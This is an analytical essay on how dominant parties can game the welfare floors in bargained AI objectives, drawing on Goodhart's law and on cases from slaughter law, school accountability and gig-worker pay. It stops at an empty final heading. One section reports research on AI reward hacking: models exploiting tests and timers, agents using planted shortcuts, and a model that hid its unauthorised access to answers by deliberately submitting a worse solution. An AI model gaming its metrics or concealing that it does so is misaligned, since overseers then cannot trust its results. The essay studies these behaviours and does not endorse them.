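# How powerful parties can game the welfare floors placed on AI objectives

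## What a welfare floor is and why it needs a metric

A welfare floor is a minimum level of welfare that an agreement must leave to certain people or beings, whatever else it does. Minimum wages and guaranteed incomes are similar ideas. In AI governance, a floor applies when several powerful parties, such as states or companies, negotiate over what a shared AI system should pursue. Their deal can benefit all of them and still do great harm to people who had no part in it, and a floor rules out such deals. Checking whether a deal meets the floor requires a measurable quantity, the metric, and a party that finds the floor burdensome can manipulate the metric instead of improving welfare. Almost all the evidence about this comes from wage laws, poverty targets and similar guarantees for people, so applying it to AI objectives is reasoning by analogy.

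### How a bargain can set an AI system's objective

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, considered two states, companies or individuals that could build one AI system to serve them both. If they cannot agree on its policy, each gets its own system, which between states could mean an arms race. Bargaining theorists use the term "disagreement point" for what each party gets if the talks fail.

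The best-known account of where such talks should end is *The Bargaining Problem*, by the mathematician John Nash (1950). Nash gave each party a utility, a number for how much it wants an outcome, and set that number at zero for no cooperation. He showed that a few assumptions, including that the parties waste no joint gains and have equal bargaining skill, single out the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains. In his example, Bill and Jack barter household objects. The swap with the highest product is Bill's book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. By the utilities Nash assigned, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60.

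Because the rule multiplies the parties' gains, a near-zero gain for either one greatly lowers the product, which gives each party some protection. A party's protection shrinks as its bargaining power falls. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) analyzes a version in which an AI system and humans bargain with unequal weights. As the AI's weight approaches one, the agreement moves to the deal the AI likes best among those the humans would still prefer to no deal.

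*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) presents two alternatives to Nash's rule. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its maximum possible gain, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. The paper adds that a designer must specify the disagreement point, which is the fallback, but usually leaves it implicit. Even the egalitarian solution depends only on the gains of the parties to the bargain.

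The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) lists a form of Nash bargaining among the methods for training machine learning models on conflicting preferences. It treats strategic reporting by the parties as a central problem.

A moral parliament is a bargain among moral theories instead of among owners. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed it for a person who does not know which theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely the person thinks it is to be true. The delegates trade votes and propose compromises, then vote. In the version Newberry and Ord favour, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The advantage of a parliament is that the delegates can make deals. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a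 donor torn equally between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the two cancel out. Delegates who could bargain would send all of it to malaria nets, which both theories rank above nothing. An AI system could in principle take its objective from such a parliament.

### Who gets left out

A party's share of a bargain depends on what it can bring or withhold. Contractarians, the philosophers who ground morality in agreement among self-interested people, have argued for decades about what this means for those with little to bring or withhold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains that the parties to such an agreement must be able to contribute to cooperation, or at least threaten it, which may exclude the severely disabled, the global poor and animals. The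 philosopher John Rawls described the result of bargaining from unconstrained starting positions as "to each according to his threat advantage".

Cook (2015), in *Liberalism, Contractarianism and the Problem of Exclusion*, distinguishes two reasons for being excluded from a social contract. Some cannot make agreements at all, while others can but have "so little to offer" that nobody gains by contracting with them. Poor people are mostly excluded for the second reason, because they can negotiate but lack leverage. Animals and people not yet born are excluded for the first. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, begins from the obstacles to extending an agreement between equals across generations. AI systems may be excluded too. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that AI systems will adopt good values of their own accord only if people rethink the moral status of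 artificial agents. If any of those systems have interests, a deal among humans can harm those interests.

Suppose two states share a river and build an AI system to allocate its water. Villagers who belong to neither state live downstream. One policy sends nearly all the water to the two states and gives each a gain of 6, for a product of 36. Another leaves the villagers enough to live on and gives each state a gain of 5, for a product of 25. Under Nash's rule, the states adopt the first policy because its product is larger. The villagers' thirst doesn't reduce either state's gain, so it doesn't affect the product.

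A moral parliament treats outsiders better, but only indirectly, through delegates whose theories count their welfare. In Newberry and Ord's example, a woman named Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has 40% credence in a theory that counts only human welfare, 30% in one that adds vertebrates, 10% in one that counts all animals, and 20% in a flat ban on eating pork. The pigs and clams have no seats themselves. In a parliament of a hundred, ten delegates care about the welfare of clams, and there would be none if Kira had no credence in the theory that counts all animals.

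One response is to imagine a fairer bargain. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) includes a prompt that has a language model list everyone involved in a situation, simulate a negotiation among them and ask what each would consent to. Actual power drops out of the simulation but still matters outside it, because real parties have to accept the list of stakeholders and abide by the answer.

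Another response is to maximise everyone's total or average welfare. This counts outsiders' welfare but guarantees them no minimum. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) proves this for a system that divides a limited budget of human feedback among groups. For any size of shortfall, there are cases in which the budget could meet every group's minimum, yet every division that maximises average welfare leaves one group that far below its minimum.

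Unlike both, a floor lets the powerful go on bargaining among themselves but limits what they may agree to. This relies on a point that the advocacy organisation Animal Ethics makes against contractarians who exclude animals, which is that a contract can protect beings other than the people who frame it.

### The parts of a floor

A welfare floor is a limit on which deals are admissible. The dominant bargainers, meaning the parties whose agreement is needed and who can shape the terms, may choose any deal that leaves every protected party at or above the minimum. In the river case, a floor rules out the first policy, so the states settle for the second, the best remaining option for them. The villagers don't need a vote for this to work, but they do need someone to hold the states to the floor.

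Turning that idea into a rule that somebody can apply means choosing its coverage, metric and threshold. Coverage is who the floor protects, and when or in what circumstances. For example, it could protect every villager or only registered households, all year or only in the dry season. The metric is the quantity that decides whether the floor is met, here perhaps litres of water per person per day. The threshold is the value the metric must reach, say 50 litres.

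The baseline, the situation against which gains and harms are measured, is the easiest of the four to overlook. A village that had 60 litres last year and has 50 now meets a floor of 50 litres but not a floor that forbids any loss since last year. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) writes floors for individuals or groups into an AI model's objective and measures welfare from a baseline in which the model picks between two options at random. With that baseline, a threshold of zero guarantees only that nobody does worse than they would under the random choice.

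A welfare floor needs a metric because nobody can measure welfare directly, and the bargainers need to know which deals are open to them before they sign. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) models this problem with a regulator who has a true goal G but knows too little to act on it. She instead uses a proxy M and permits any state of the world s in which M(s) ≥ c, where c is a threshold she chooses. A welfare floor has the same form. Litres of water are a fair stand-in for the villagers' welfare, since people need water to live, but the count leaves out whether the water is clean and how far anyone has to carry it. Wojtowicz and colleagues concede a similar limit in their own work, where the guarantee holds only for the approximation if the model's features omit something people care about.

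### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Goodhart's law now means, more generally, that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways this happens.

- Regressional: any metric is partly noise, so choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors, as when the best-supplied villages on paper include those with faulty meters.
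- Extremal: a relationship that held in ordinary conditions breaks down at the extremes, as when more water helps a village up to the point where it floods the fields.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between metric and goal, as when someone sites windmills by a map of wind speeds and builds so many that they change the wind.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, breaks the link.

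Random error alone can make a metric harmful to maximise. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a metric as the goal plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a bell curve, Goodhart's law is very weak. If huge discrepancies are common enough compared with huge values of the goal, then among the top scores, higher scores go with worse results. A welfare floor is less exposed to this problem than a target to be maximised, because meeting a modest threshold does not require extreme scores.

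The floor is far more exposed to the adversarial variant. Once the floor has determined which deals are admissible, the dominant bargainers search those deals for the one they like best, and they know exactly which number they have to hit. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest parallel is the cobra effect. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. In their model of such cases, the agent finds a cause of the metric that the regulator was not watching and increases it. For the states on the river, that cause might be salt water, which adds litres to the supply but nothing that anyone can drink.

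In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the regulator chooses the metric and the threshold herself, and the agents then react. The model does not cover the possibility that parties who negotiate an AI system's objective also negotiate the floor, and so influence its threshold, coverage and metric.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming a floor means raising the metric, or lowering the threshold it must reach, without the gain in welfare that the floor is meant to secure. For example, if a floor requires 50 litres of water, delivering 50 litres of undrinkable water is gaming. Several related problems are not gaming and need different remedies.

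Suppose the states discover that they can supply 50 clean litres at a tenth of the expected cost by mending leaky pipes. They have complied with the floor, and the villagers have their water. The states want to spend as little as possible, just as they do when they send salt water, so their motive is a poor guide to whether they have gamed the floor.

Changing the metric can also be honest. The states might replace "50 litres" with "40 litres fit to drink". If ten of the old 50 litres were unusable, the villagers lose nothing, even though a critic could call the lower number a weakened floor, and the new rule is harder to satisfy with salt water. But the change is gaming if the definition of "fit to drink" allows brackish water.

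Gaming also differs from fraud. A state that forges its meter readings never supplied the 50 litres, and an inspector with a working meter can show this. When a state games the floor, the 50 litres do arrive, so even the most careful audit of the meters will confirm the reading. Better auditing is therefore an effective defence against fraud but does little to prevent gaming.

When beneficiaries misreport, the weak party distorts the measurement to get more protection, whereas gaming by dominant bargainers leaves the weak party with less. Villagers may overstate the size of their households, for example, and McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2022) found in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* that poor families in the country of Georgia manipulate the scores that set their benefits.

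The test that separates these cases is whether the protected party's welfare rose in line with the floor's purpose. The metric can't show this, because it looks the same whether or not it has been gamed. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as illness in the villages or the hours people spend fetching water. It should be compared with what would have happened under honest compliance in the same year, since villagers can do badly in a drought even when the states fully honour the floor. The answer will often be a matter of degree, as when villagers get clean water in some months and salt water in others. Independent evidence is much harder to get for animals, and harder still for people not yet born, so the test may not settle those cases.

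## Why a binding floor creates an incentive to game it

A floor binds when the dominant bargainers would choose a deal below it if they could. The river states would rather keep the villagers' water, so they gain from any way of getting the meters to read 50 litres while giving up less than the floor requires. How much they gain depends on how demanding the floor is and how much they would give up by complying honestly. This gain can be calculated using the formula that Wojtowicz and colleagues use for their floors.

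### Harm-bounded alignment

Wojtowicz and colleagues study an AI model that repeatedly picks one of two options, such as two answers to a question or two patients who need the same kidney. They describe every option by a list of features. For a patient, these include the years spent waiting and the years of life that a transplant would add. They then look for the model that solves the following problem, which they call harm-bounded alignment:

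maximise the sum of w_n (θ_n · ψ) over all n, subject to θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n for every n

- n stands for a person.
- θ_n (theta) lists how much person n cares about each feature, with a negative number for anything she dislikes.
- ψ (psi) lists how far the model's choices move each feature, on average, compared with choosing at random.
- θ_n · ψ is person n's welfare. To find it, multiply each entry of θ_n by the matching entry of ψ and add up the results.
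- w_n is the weight of her welfare in the total.
- b_n is her floor.

Suppose the river AI affects how many litres of water a villager gets each day and how many hours she spends fetching it. She values a litre at 1 and an hour at −3, so her θ_n is (1, −3). A policy that brings her ten more litres but adds an hour of fetching has ψ = (10, 1), and her welfare is 10 − 3 = 7. This policy meets a floor of 5 but not a floor of 9.

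Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best model with floors also maximises an ordinary weighted total without floors, in which person n's weight is w_n + η_n instead of w_n. The extra weight η_n (eta) is called a multiplier. It can be positive only if person n's welfare ends up exactly at her floor, and is otherwise zero. If the villager's weight is 0.1 and her multiplier is 0.4, the model gives her a total weight of 0.5. The floor therefore gives her more influence, at the expense of people who wanted something else.

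The floors can be lenient or strict. One version lets each person lose up to a set fraction of the most she could have gained. The strictest version sets everyone's floor at the highest level that all of them can reach at once, and no model can satisfy floors higher than that.

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the effect of floors using Community Alignment, a dataset in which people from five countries chose between answers from language models. They estimated θ_n for 2,387 annotators over 15 features, then calculated how each annotator would fare under different models. Three models had no floors. One maximised total welfare, one was trained in the standard way on everyone's pooled judgments, and one in effect let a randomly chosen annotator decide each question. All three left some annotators worse off than choosing answers at random would. With floors, nobody fell below the chosen level,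 but average welfare dropped, and dropped further as the floor tightened.

Most of that loss came from a small number of annotators whose floors were binding. Removing one of them from the data removes the constraint and raises everyone else's welfare. Nobody in this experiment was bargaining, and the people responsible for the loss can be identified only roughly. When Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated each person's effect on each other person from two random halves of the choices, the two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.39. Still, if a few people account for most of the loss from a floor, the others have a strong motive to get them excluded.

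### The shadow price of a floor

If b_n rises by one small unit, the best achievable total falls by η_n. Economists call a multiplier like η_n a shadow price because it acts as a price for a constraint that nobody buys or sells.

The total includes the protected person's own welfare, so the loss to everyone else is larger than η_n. Suppose the villager has a weight of 0.1 and a multiplier of 0.4. When her floor rises by one unit, her own gain adds 0.1 to the total, but the total still falls by 0.4, so the others lose 0.5, which is w_n + η_n. They would get that 0.5 back if they could lower her floor by one unit. If the bargainers give a protected party no weight, w_n is zero and the shadow price is η_n.

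The shadow price tends to rise as the floor tightens. Suppose the villagers get 10 litres a day under the policy the states prefer and 50 under the policy the floor requires, and the states' combined gain falls from 12 to 10. If the states alternated the two policies daily, the villagers would average 30 litres and the states would gain 11. Going from 10 litres to 30 therefore reduces the states' gain by at most 1, and possibly by less if mending leaks delivers 30 litres with a smaller loss. Since the whole move reduces their gain by 2, going from 30 to 50 must reduce it by at least 1.

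The same argument works for any two floors. The best achievable total is therefore concave in the threshold, which means that each further rise in the threshold lowers the total by at least as much as the previous rise of the same size. Nash's rule multiplies the bargainers' gains instead of adding them, but maximising a product is equivalent to maximising the sum of the logarithms, so the same pattern holds for the sum of the logarithms of the gains.

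The argument requires that the bargainers can mix deals. This is always possible in Wojtowicz and colleagues' framework, because the model can answer some questions one way and some another. States deciding whether to build a dam can't mix the two options, so one step may require a large sacrifice and the next none.

A floor that doesn't bind has a shadow price of zero, so nobody has a reason to game it. Dominant bargainers would usually gain most from weakening the floors that require them to give up the most.

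### Four ways to loosen the constraint

Return to the villager whose welfare is 7, and suppose her floor is 9. The states could comply honestly by laying a pipe that saves her the extra hour, which would raise her welfare to 10. They could also keep the old policy and change one of four things in the constraint θ_n · ψ ≥ b_n:

- The set of n, which determines coverage. If the states strike her off the list of protected people, the constraint no longer applies to her. Leaving her worst months out of the average that makes up ψ has a similar effect.
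- The features. If nobody records the hours she spends fetching water, her score is 10.
- The threshold b_n. A floor of 7 admits the old policy as it stands.
- Her θ_n. If she comes to mind the fetching less, or if somebody estimates that she does, the −3 might become −1. Her score is then 9.

In every case she still has ten more litres and one more hour of fetching. This list is an interpretation of the formula. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not discuss attacks on the floor, though they acknowledge that whoever sets b_n gains power.

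A floor's coverage can shrink without anyone intending harm. Over 3,000 people contributed to Community Alignment, and Wojtowicz and colleagues kept the 2,387 who had given at least 20 responses. The filter is sensible, because a handful of choices gives a poor estimate of what someone wants. But a floor built on the filtered data would have no b_n for the people removed.

### How much gaming pays

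The dominant bargainers will usually combine gaming with real improvement. Suppose the metric must rise by 8 units, and each unit of real improvement costs them p. Gaming gets harder as the easy tricks run out, so suppose that gaming g units costs g²/6 in total. The marginal cost of gaming is then g/3, the derivative of g²/6. They keep gaming until this marginal cost reaches p, which happens at 3p units, and make up the rest with real improvement. If 3p is 8 or more, they game all 8 units.

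| Cost of real improvement per unit (p) | Units gamed | Units of real improvement | Total cost | Cost of full honest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 10.7 | 24 |

Higher stakes lead to more gaming. When p doubles from 1 to 2, the villagers' real gain falls from 5 units to 2, although the metric rises by 8 in both cases.

As long as some of the improvement is real, p is also the shadow price, the amount the states would save if the requirement fell by one unit. If the requirement rose from 8 to 10 while p stayed at 1, the states would still game 3 units, and the two extra units would be real. But because of concavity, real units tend to get more expensive as the requirement rises, so the states game more.

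*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) derives a similar mixture for people who can improve or fake a trait that an algorithm scores. If both costs rise with the square of the amount, doubling the cost of improvement doubles the ratio of faking to real improvement. When faking costs less and both costs rise almost linearly, people fake nearly everything.

The model in *Who's Gaming the System?* (2024) also has a cost of gaming that starts at zero and rises at an increasing rate, so a little gaming is always worthwhile, however low the stakes. It allows some parties to be more averse to gaming than others. Dominant bargainers probably find gaming easy, since they know the rules and may have helped to write them. If gaming cost the states g²/12 instead of g²/6, they would game 6 units even at p = 1.

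Gaming also makes the metric less informative. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) shows that as an allocation depends more on a score, differences in the score reflect more skill at gaming and less of the trait it is meant to measure.

The numbers in the table are invented, and a different cost of gaming would change them. Some tricks, such as drilling wells into a salty aquifer, have a large fixed cost. In the example, gaming saves the states 1.5 when p is 1 and 6 when p is 2. A fixed cost of 3 would therefore deter gaming when p is 1 but not when p is 2, and raising p from 1 to 2 would increase gaming from zero to 6 units.

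### Why weak parties end up at the floor

A gamed metric does the most damage to parties who get only what the floor requires, and bargaining tends to leave weak parties in that position. Suppose two parties divide 100 units, and without a deal the weaker one would have 10 and the stronger one nothing. Under the weighted Nash bargaining rule, the weaker party gets its 10 plus its bargaining weight times the remaining 90. It gets 55 with a weight of one half, 19 with a weight of one tenth, and 10.9 with a weight of one hundredth.

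A floor of 30 has no effect at equal power, because the weaker party already gets 55. When the weaker party's weight is one tenth, the floor raises its share from 19 to 30. If the stronger party can game 10 of those 30 units, the weaker party really receives only 20. The same gaming would make no difference at equal power.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* proves a similar result for a model in which an AI system bargains with humans who supply it with labour and infrastructure. The humans' share never rises as the AI's bargaining power grows. In the limit, an AI that still needs humans but doesn't care about them leaves them with either what they would have had without a deal or the smallest payment that keeps them productive, whichever is larger. Both amounts can be less than humans had before the AI existed. Caring about humans helps, but if the AI cares only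 about a measurable proxy for their welfare, they get less protection than its apparent concern suggests.

Protected parties outside the bargain have no bargaining weight, so they get only what the floor requires unless the dominant bargainers need them or care about them. Getting only the minimum leaves them no margin to absorb an error in the metric.

### Whether gaming requires intent

The states in the example choose to game the floor. But if they let an AI system choose the policy, the system may game the floor without anyone deciding that it should. Researchers call it "reward hacking" when an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that the system is often optimising the objective exactly as its designers wrote it.

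There is now a lot of evidence that trained systems game the measures used to score them. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recounts cases from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which leading models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), exploited visible tests, reused stored answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. The survey also cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for a sibling model with extra reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for high scores. It treats this comparison as suggestive only. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested models in simple text-based worlds with a visible reward and a hidden safety objective. Without any training on these tasks, leading models earned high rewards while falling short on the hidden objective.

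*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest parallel to the gaming-cost example. It tested seven AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on three kinds of prediction task. Each task contained a planted shortcut that raised the agent's score on a public test but failed on hidden data. The agents used such shortcuts in 57.1% of runs. Telling the agents not to use them lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%.

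The rate also fell as the datasets grew, from 70.7% on the smallest to 47.9% on the largest. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest pattern easier to learn, which corresponds to a lower p in the example. One of the three tasks did not follow this trend, and they think its shortcut remained the easiest way to get a high score. When they cheated, most of the agents usually recognised the problem, either naming the shortcut or questioning the method.

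An agent that recognises a shortcut may not be aiming at the score itself. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for that aim directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents about its grader, the automated process that scores its work. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

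Each copy then faced a task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. The figures for an early version were 40% and 24%. Training had made the model much more responsive to what it believed would score well.

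Højmark and colleagues call this tendency reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. They explain in a companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that a model can learn a narrow habit, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about rewards. An AI system could learn to send salt water to the villagers in the same way, because policies that did so scored well in training. A reward-seeking system could be more dangerous because it could also look for new gaps in the metric after the old ones were closed.

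A system that games a welfare floor might also hide that it is doing so. Højmark and colleagues cite a case reported by the AI company Anthropic in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". None of these experiments involved a welfare floor or a bargained objective, so we cannot infer from them how often a deployed system would game one. But they show that gaming can emerge from training even when nobody asks for it.

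### Random errors and chosen errors

Statistical models of Goodhart's law usually treat the gap between metric and goal as random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric higher eventually does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it eventually harms the goal. Under the strong form, even if the metric correlates with the goal at 0.9, selecting a group smaller than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

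That analysis mostly assumes that the error is unrelated to the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop this assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If the goal and the error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the metric becomes less and less informative but the goal keeps rising, a result they call benign. In another case, where large errors tend to occur with low values of the goal, pushing the metric up drives the goal to its minimum.

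Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that the strong form is the plausible default for general-purpose AI under heavy optimisation. They reason that the milder outcomes require narrow conditions and that nobody can tell in advance when optimising the metric will start to harm the goal. Their judgement depends on errors that nobody has measured, and the benign case shows that it need not always hold.

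Random error alone should do fairly little harm to a welfare floor, because welfare only has to reach the threshold. But Majka and El-Mhamdi note that they considered only settings without a malicious or adversarial player, and dominant bargainers choose deliberately among the deals that pass.

Suppose many policies all deliver 50 litres by the meter, while their real value to the villagers ranges from 30 to 70 and averages 50. A policy drawn at random would give the villagers 50 on average, and the metric would look sound. But if providing real value uses up the states' money or water, they will pick the policy worth 30. An AI system that searches for the states' best option will pick it too, even if it has no information about what the villagers can drink. If a more capable system finds a policy that is worth 10 and still reads 50 on the meter, it will pick that one instead.

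## Changing who the floor covers

Dominant bargainers can narrow a floor's coverage openly by excluding a whole category of people or beings. They can also keep the list of protected parties unchanged but reclassify some of its members, average welfare across them, count their welfare during only some hours, or benefit when the worst-off leave or die.

### Leaving out a category

The US Humane Methods of Slaughter Act of 1958, a welfare floor for animals, requires slaughterhouses to make cattle, pigs, sheep and "other livestock" insensible to pain before killing them. The US Department of Agriculture, which enforces the act, does not count poultry as livestock. American slaughterhouses kill over nine billion birds a year, according to the lawyers Wagman and McCurdy. Because chickens and turkeys make up more than 98% of the land animals slaughtered (Friedrich 2015, *Still in the Jungle*),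 even perfect compliance with the act would benefit fewer than one animal in fifty.

The department decided how to read Congress's phrase "other livestock". Its Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) restated its position in *Treatment of Live Poultry Before Slaughter* (2005), telling poultry plants that no specific federal humane slaughter statute applied to them, but that they should follow "good commercial practices", which include humane treatment. FSIS based this on a food inspection law, under which mistreatment matters because it makes the meat more likely to be adulterated.

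The Humane Society of the United States sued, alleging that plants shackle and shock live birds and drop some into scalding water still alive, according to the advocacy group United Poultry Concerns. In 2008 a federal judge ruled for the department, finding "unambiguous congressional intent" to leave poultry out, as Poultry World's *Chicken are not ‘livestock’* (2008) reported. The judge based the ruling on what Congress meant in 1958, not on whether birds suffer. A year later an appeals court threw the case out because the society had no standing to sue, according to the Los Angeles Times (2009). The advocacy group Mercy for Animals (2020) has since petitioned the department, arguing that existing law already lets it protect poultry.

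None of this shows that poultry producers obtained the exclusion, so the case is better evidence of how much a boundary can matter than of deliberate gaming. The boundary also matters more when people eat chicken instead of beef, because slaughterhouses then kill more animals that the act doesn't cover.

### Averaging over a group

People can stay on the list and still lose their protection if the floor applies only to a group's average. Suppose four people have welfare of 8, 6, 1 and 1, and the floor is 4. Their average is 16 ÷ 4 = 4, so they pass as one group. If an inspector splits them into {8, 6} and {1, 1}, the first group averages 7 and passes, while the second averages 1 and fails.

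Splitting the group does not always help, because the result depends on who draws the groups. If each group's average must be at least 3, the groups {8, 1} and {6, 1} both pass, with averages of 4.5 and 3.5. The states could hide each badly-off villager by pairing her with someone who is doing well. With a floor of 3 for each individual, both villagers at 1 would fall below it however they were grouped.

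Wojtowicz and colleagues' main formula gives each person a floor, but they note that it also works for groups if the designer replaces one person's preferences with the weighted sum of the members' preferences. The weights are the same w_n that determine how much each person counts in the total. If all four people have a weight of 0.25, the group scores 4, as before. If the two well-off people have weights of 0.4 and the other two have 0.1, the group scores 5.8. The bargainers could then push the two worst-off people down to zero, and the group would still score 5.6, well above a floor of 4. A member with no weight would have no effect on the score.

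There are honest reasons to prefer group floors to individual ones. Estimating one person's preferences takes a lot of data, and the annotators Wojtowicz and colleagues studied in the Community Alignment dataset made only 57 comparisons each on average. Individual floors can also let a few people lower everyone else's welfare, as they did in that dataset. But dominant bargainers can give the same reasons when they want to hide the people who are worst off.

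### Groups too small to count

The No Child Left Behind Act, signed in 2002, tried to stop American schools from hiding weak results in an average. A school had to reach a target pass rate overall and within each of several subgroups, including ethnic minorities, poor students and students with disabilities. But each state chose how many students a subgroup needed before it counted, subject to federal approval. Simpson, Gong and Marion (2006) explain in *Effect of Minimum Cell Sizes and Confidence Interval Sizes* that a subgroup below that minimum was treated as having met the target.

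The stated reasons for minimum subgroup sizes were statistical reliability and privacy. In a group of six, one student's bad morning can change the pass rate a lot, and publishing the result may reveal who failed. This justifies some minimum but hardly explains why the minimums differed so much. Maryland let schools disregard subgroups of five or fewer, while West Virginia set the limit at 50 or fewer (Education Week, 2006). In California, a subgroup needed 100 students, or 50 if they made up 15% of the school (Education Week, 2005). An Associated Press analysis found that schools were leaving nearly two million students, mostly from minorities, out of their subgroup results. *Analysis Finds Minority NCLB Scores Widely Excluded* (Olson and Jacobson, 2006) summarised this as the federal government permitting many schools to escape accountability.

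Simpson and colleagues took real test results from five states and recalculated who would pass under different minimums. These are the figures for the largest of the five:

| Minimum subgroup size | Schools that pass | Special education students left out of subgroup results |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.6% | 1.5% |
| 30 | 40.0% | 20.3% |
| 60 | 70.1% | 67.5% |
| 100 | 75.8% | 87.5% |

The pass rate quadruples although no student's score has changed. The students left out still counted towards the result for the whole school, but Simpson and colleagues thought most schools could safely ignore their performance until about 2011. They also tested another way to deal with unreliable scores, in which a school failed only if it missed the target by more than a margin of error. Widening that margin raised pass rates much less than raising the minimum size did. A state that cared only about reliability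 could therefore have kept more students in the count.

Simpson and colleagues report that states sought to reduce the effect of students with disabilities on school ratings, in part by raising the minimum. The federal report *The Inclusion of Students with Disabilities in School Accountability Systems* found that only 35% of public schools in 40 states were accountable for these students as a subgroup in the 2008–09 school year. Those schools taught 58% of the tested students with disabilities. The law that replaced No Child Left Behind still let states set the minimum, and All4Ed's *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018) warned that 36 states might be overlooking large numbers of disadvantaged students.

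A fixed minimum also gives schools a reason to reclassify students. In Arkansas the minimum was 40, and the average school had about 46 students in special education, so relabelling a handful could stop the whole subgroup from being counted. *Falling Below the Line* (Tuchman, 2015) followed over 1,000 Arkansas schools for a decade. A school's share of students in special education was about 1.5 percentage points lower when it had been below the minimum the year before than when it had been above.

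This is weak evidence of gaming. A school with few such students one year will usually have few the next, whatever its motives. Once Tuchman's model accounts for how far each school is from 40, the drop at the minimum disappears. If many schools were relabelling students to get below 40, schools would also bunch just under that number, and they don't. Tuchman does not claim that the rule caused the difference.

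There is better evidence that schools reclassify students the other way, into special education, when the rules reward it. Tuchman cites Figlio and Getzler's study of an earlier Florida system that excluded students with disabilities from school ratings. After the system began, schools became more likely to classify poor and low-scoring students as disabled, especially schools at risk of a failing grade. But other studies Tuchman reviews found no significant effect of accountability on special education numbers.

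### Counting only some hours

A floor can cover every worker and still leave out part of the working day. California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in November 2020, set a "net earnings floor" for people who drive or deliver through apps (California Business and Professions Code, *Earnings Guarantee*, 2020). Companies must pay at least 120% of the local minimum wage for each hour a driver spends driving, but they don't have to pay for time spent waiting (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2020).

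The state minimum wage is $13, and 120% of that is $15.60. The news site IVN cites estimates that drivers spend 28% to 33% of their time on the apps waiting. A driver who waits for a third of each hour is guaranteed two-thirds of $15.60, or $10.40 per hour of work. The guarantee falls below the minimum wage when waiting takes up more than one-sixth of a driver's time, because 120% of five-sixths is 100%.

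The companies chose this boundary. *In Big Win for Gig Companies, California Voters Approve Proposition 22*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes how they tried and failed to get a compromise from the legislature, then took their own measure to the voters. They said the new pay structure suited on-demand work better. That argument has some merit, because the measure lets drivers reject any request and work for competitors, so a driver could wait with two apps open and ask both companies to pay for the same hour. But that problem calls for a rule about shared waiting time, which need not exclude all waiting time.

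The two sides' estimates of drivers' pay differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The Economic Policy Institute's *Comparing worker rights under AB5 and Proposition 22* cites a UC Berkeley Labor Center estimate that the guarantee is really worth $5.64 an hour. Unpaid waiting alone would not bring it that low, so the estimate must also depend on other gaps in the measure. The *Proposition 22 Resource Center*, on the campaign site Protect App-Based Drivers & Services, cites a study in which drivers grossed an average of over $30 per "engaged hour", including tips. Like the guarantee, that figure leaves out waiting. If drivers wait for a third of their time, $30 per engaged hour is $20 per hour of work, before expenses. The study's figure is also an average, whereas a floor matters most to the drivers who earn least.

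### People who drop out of the count

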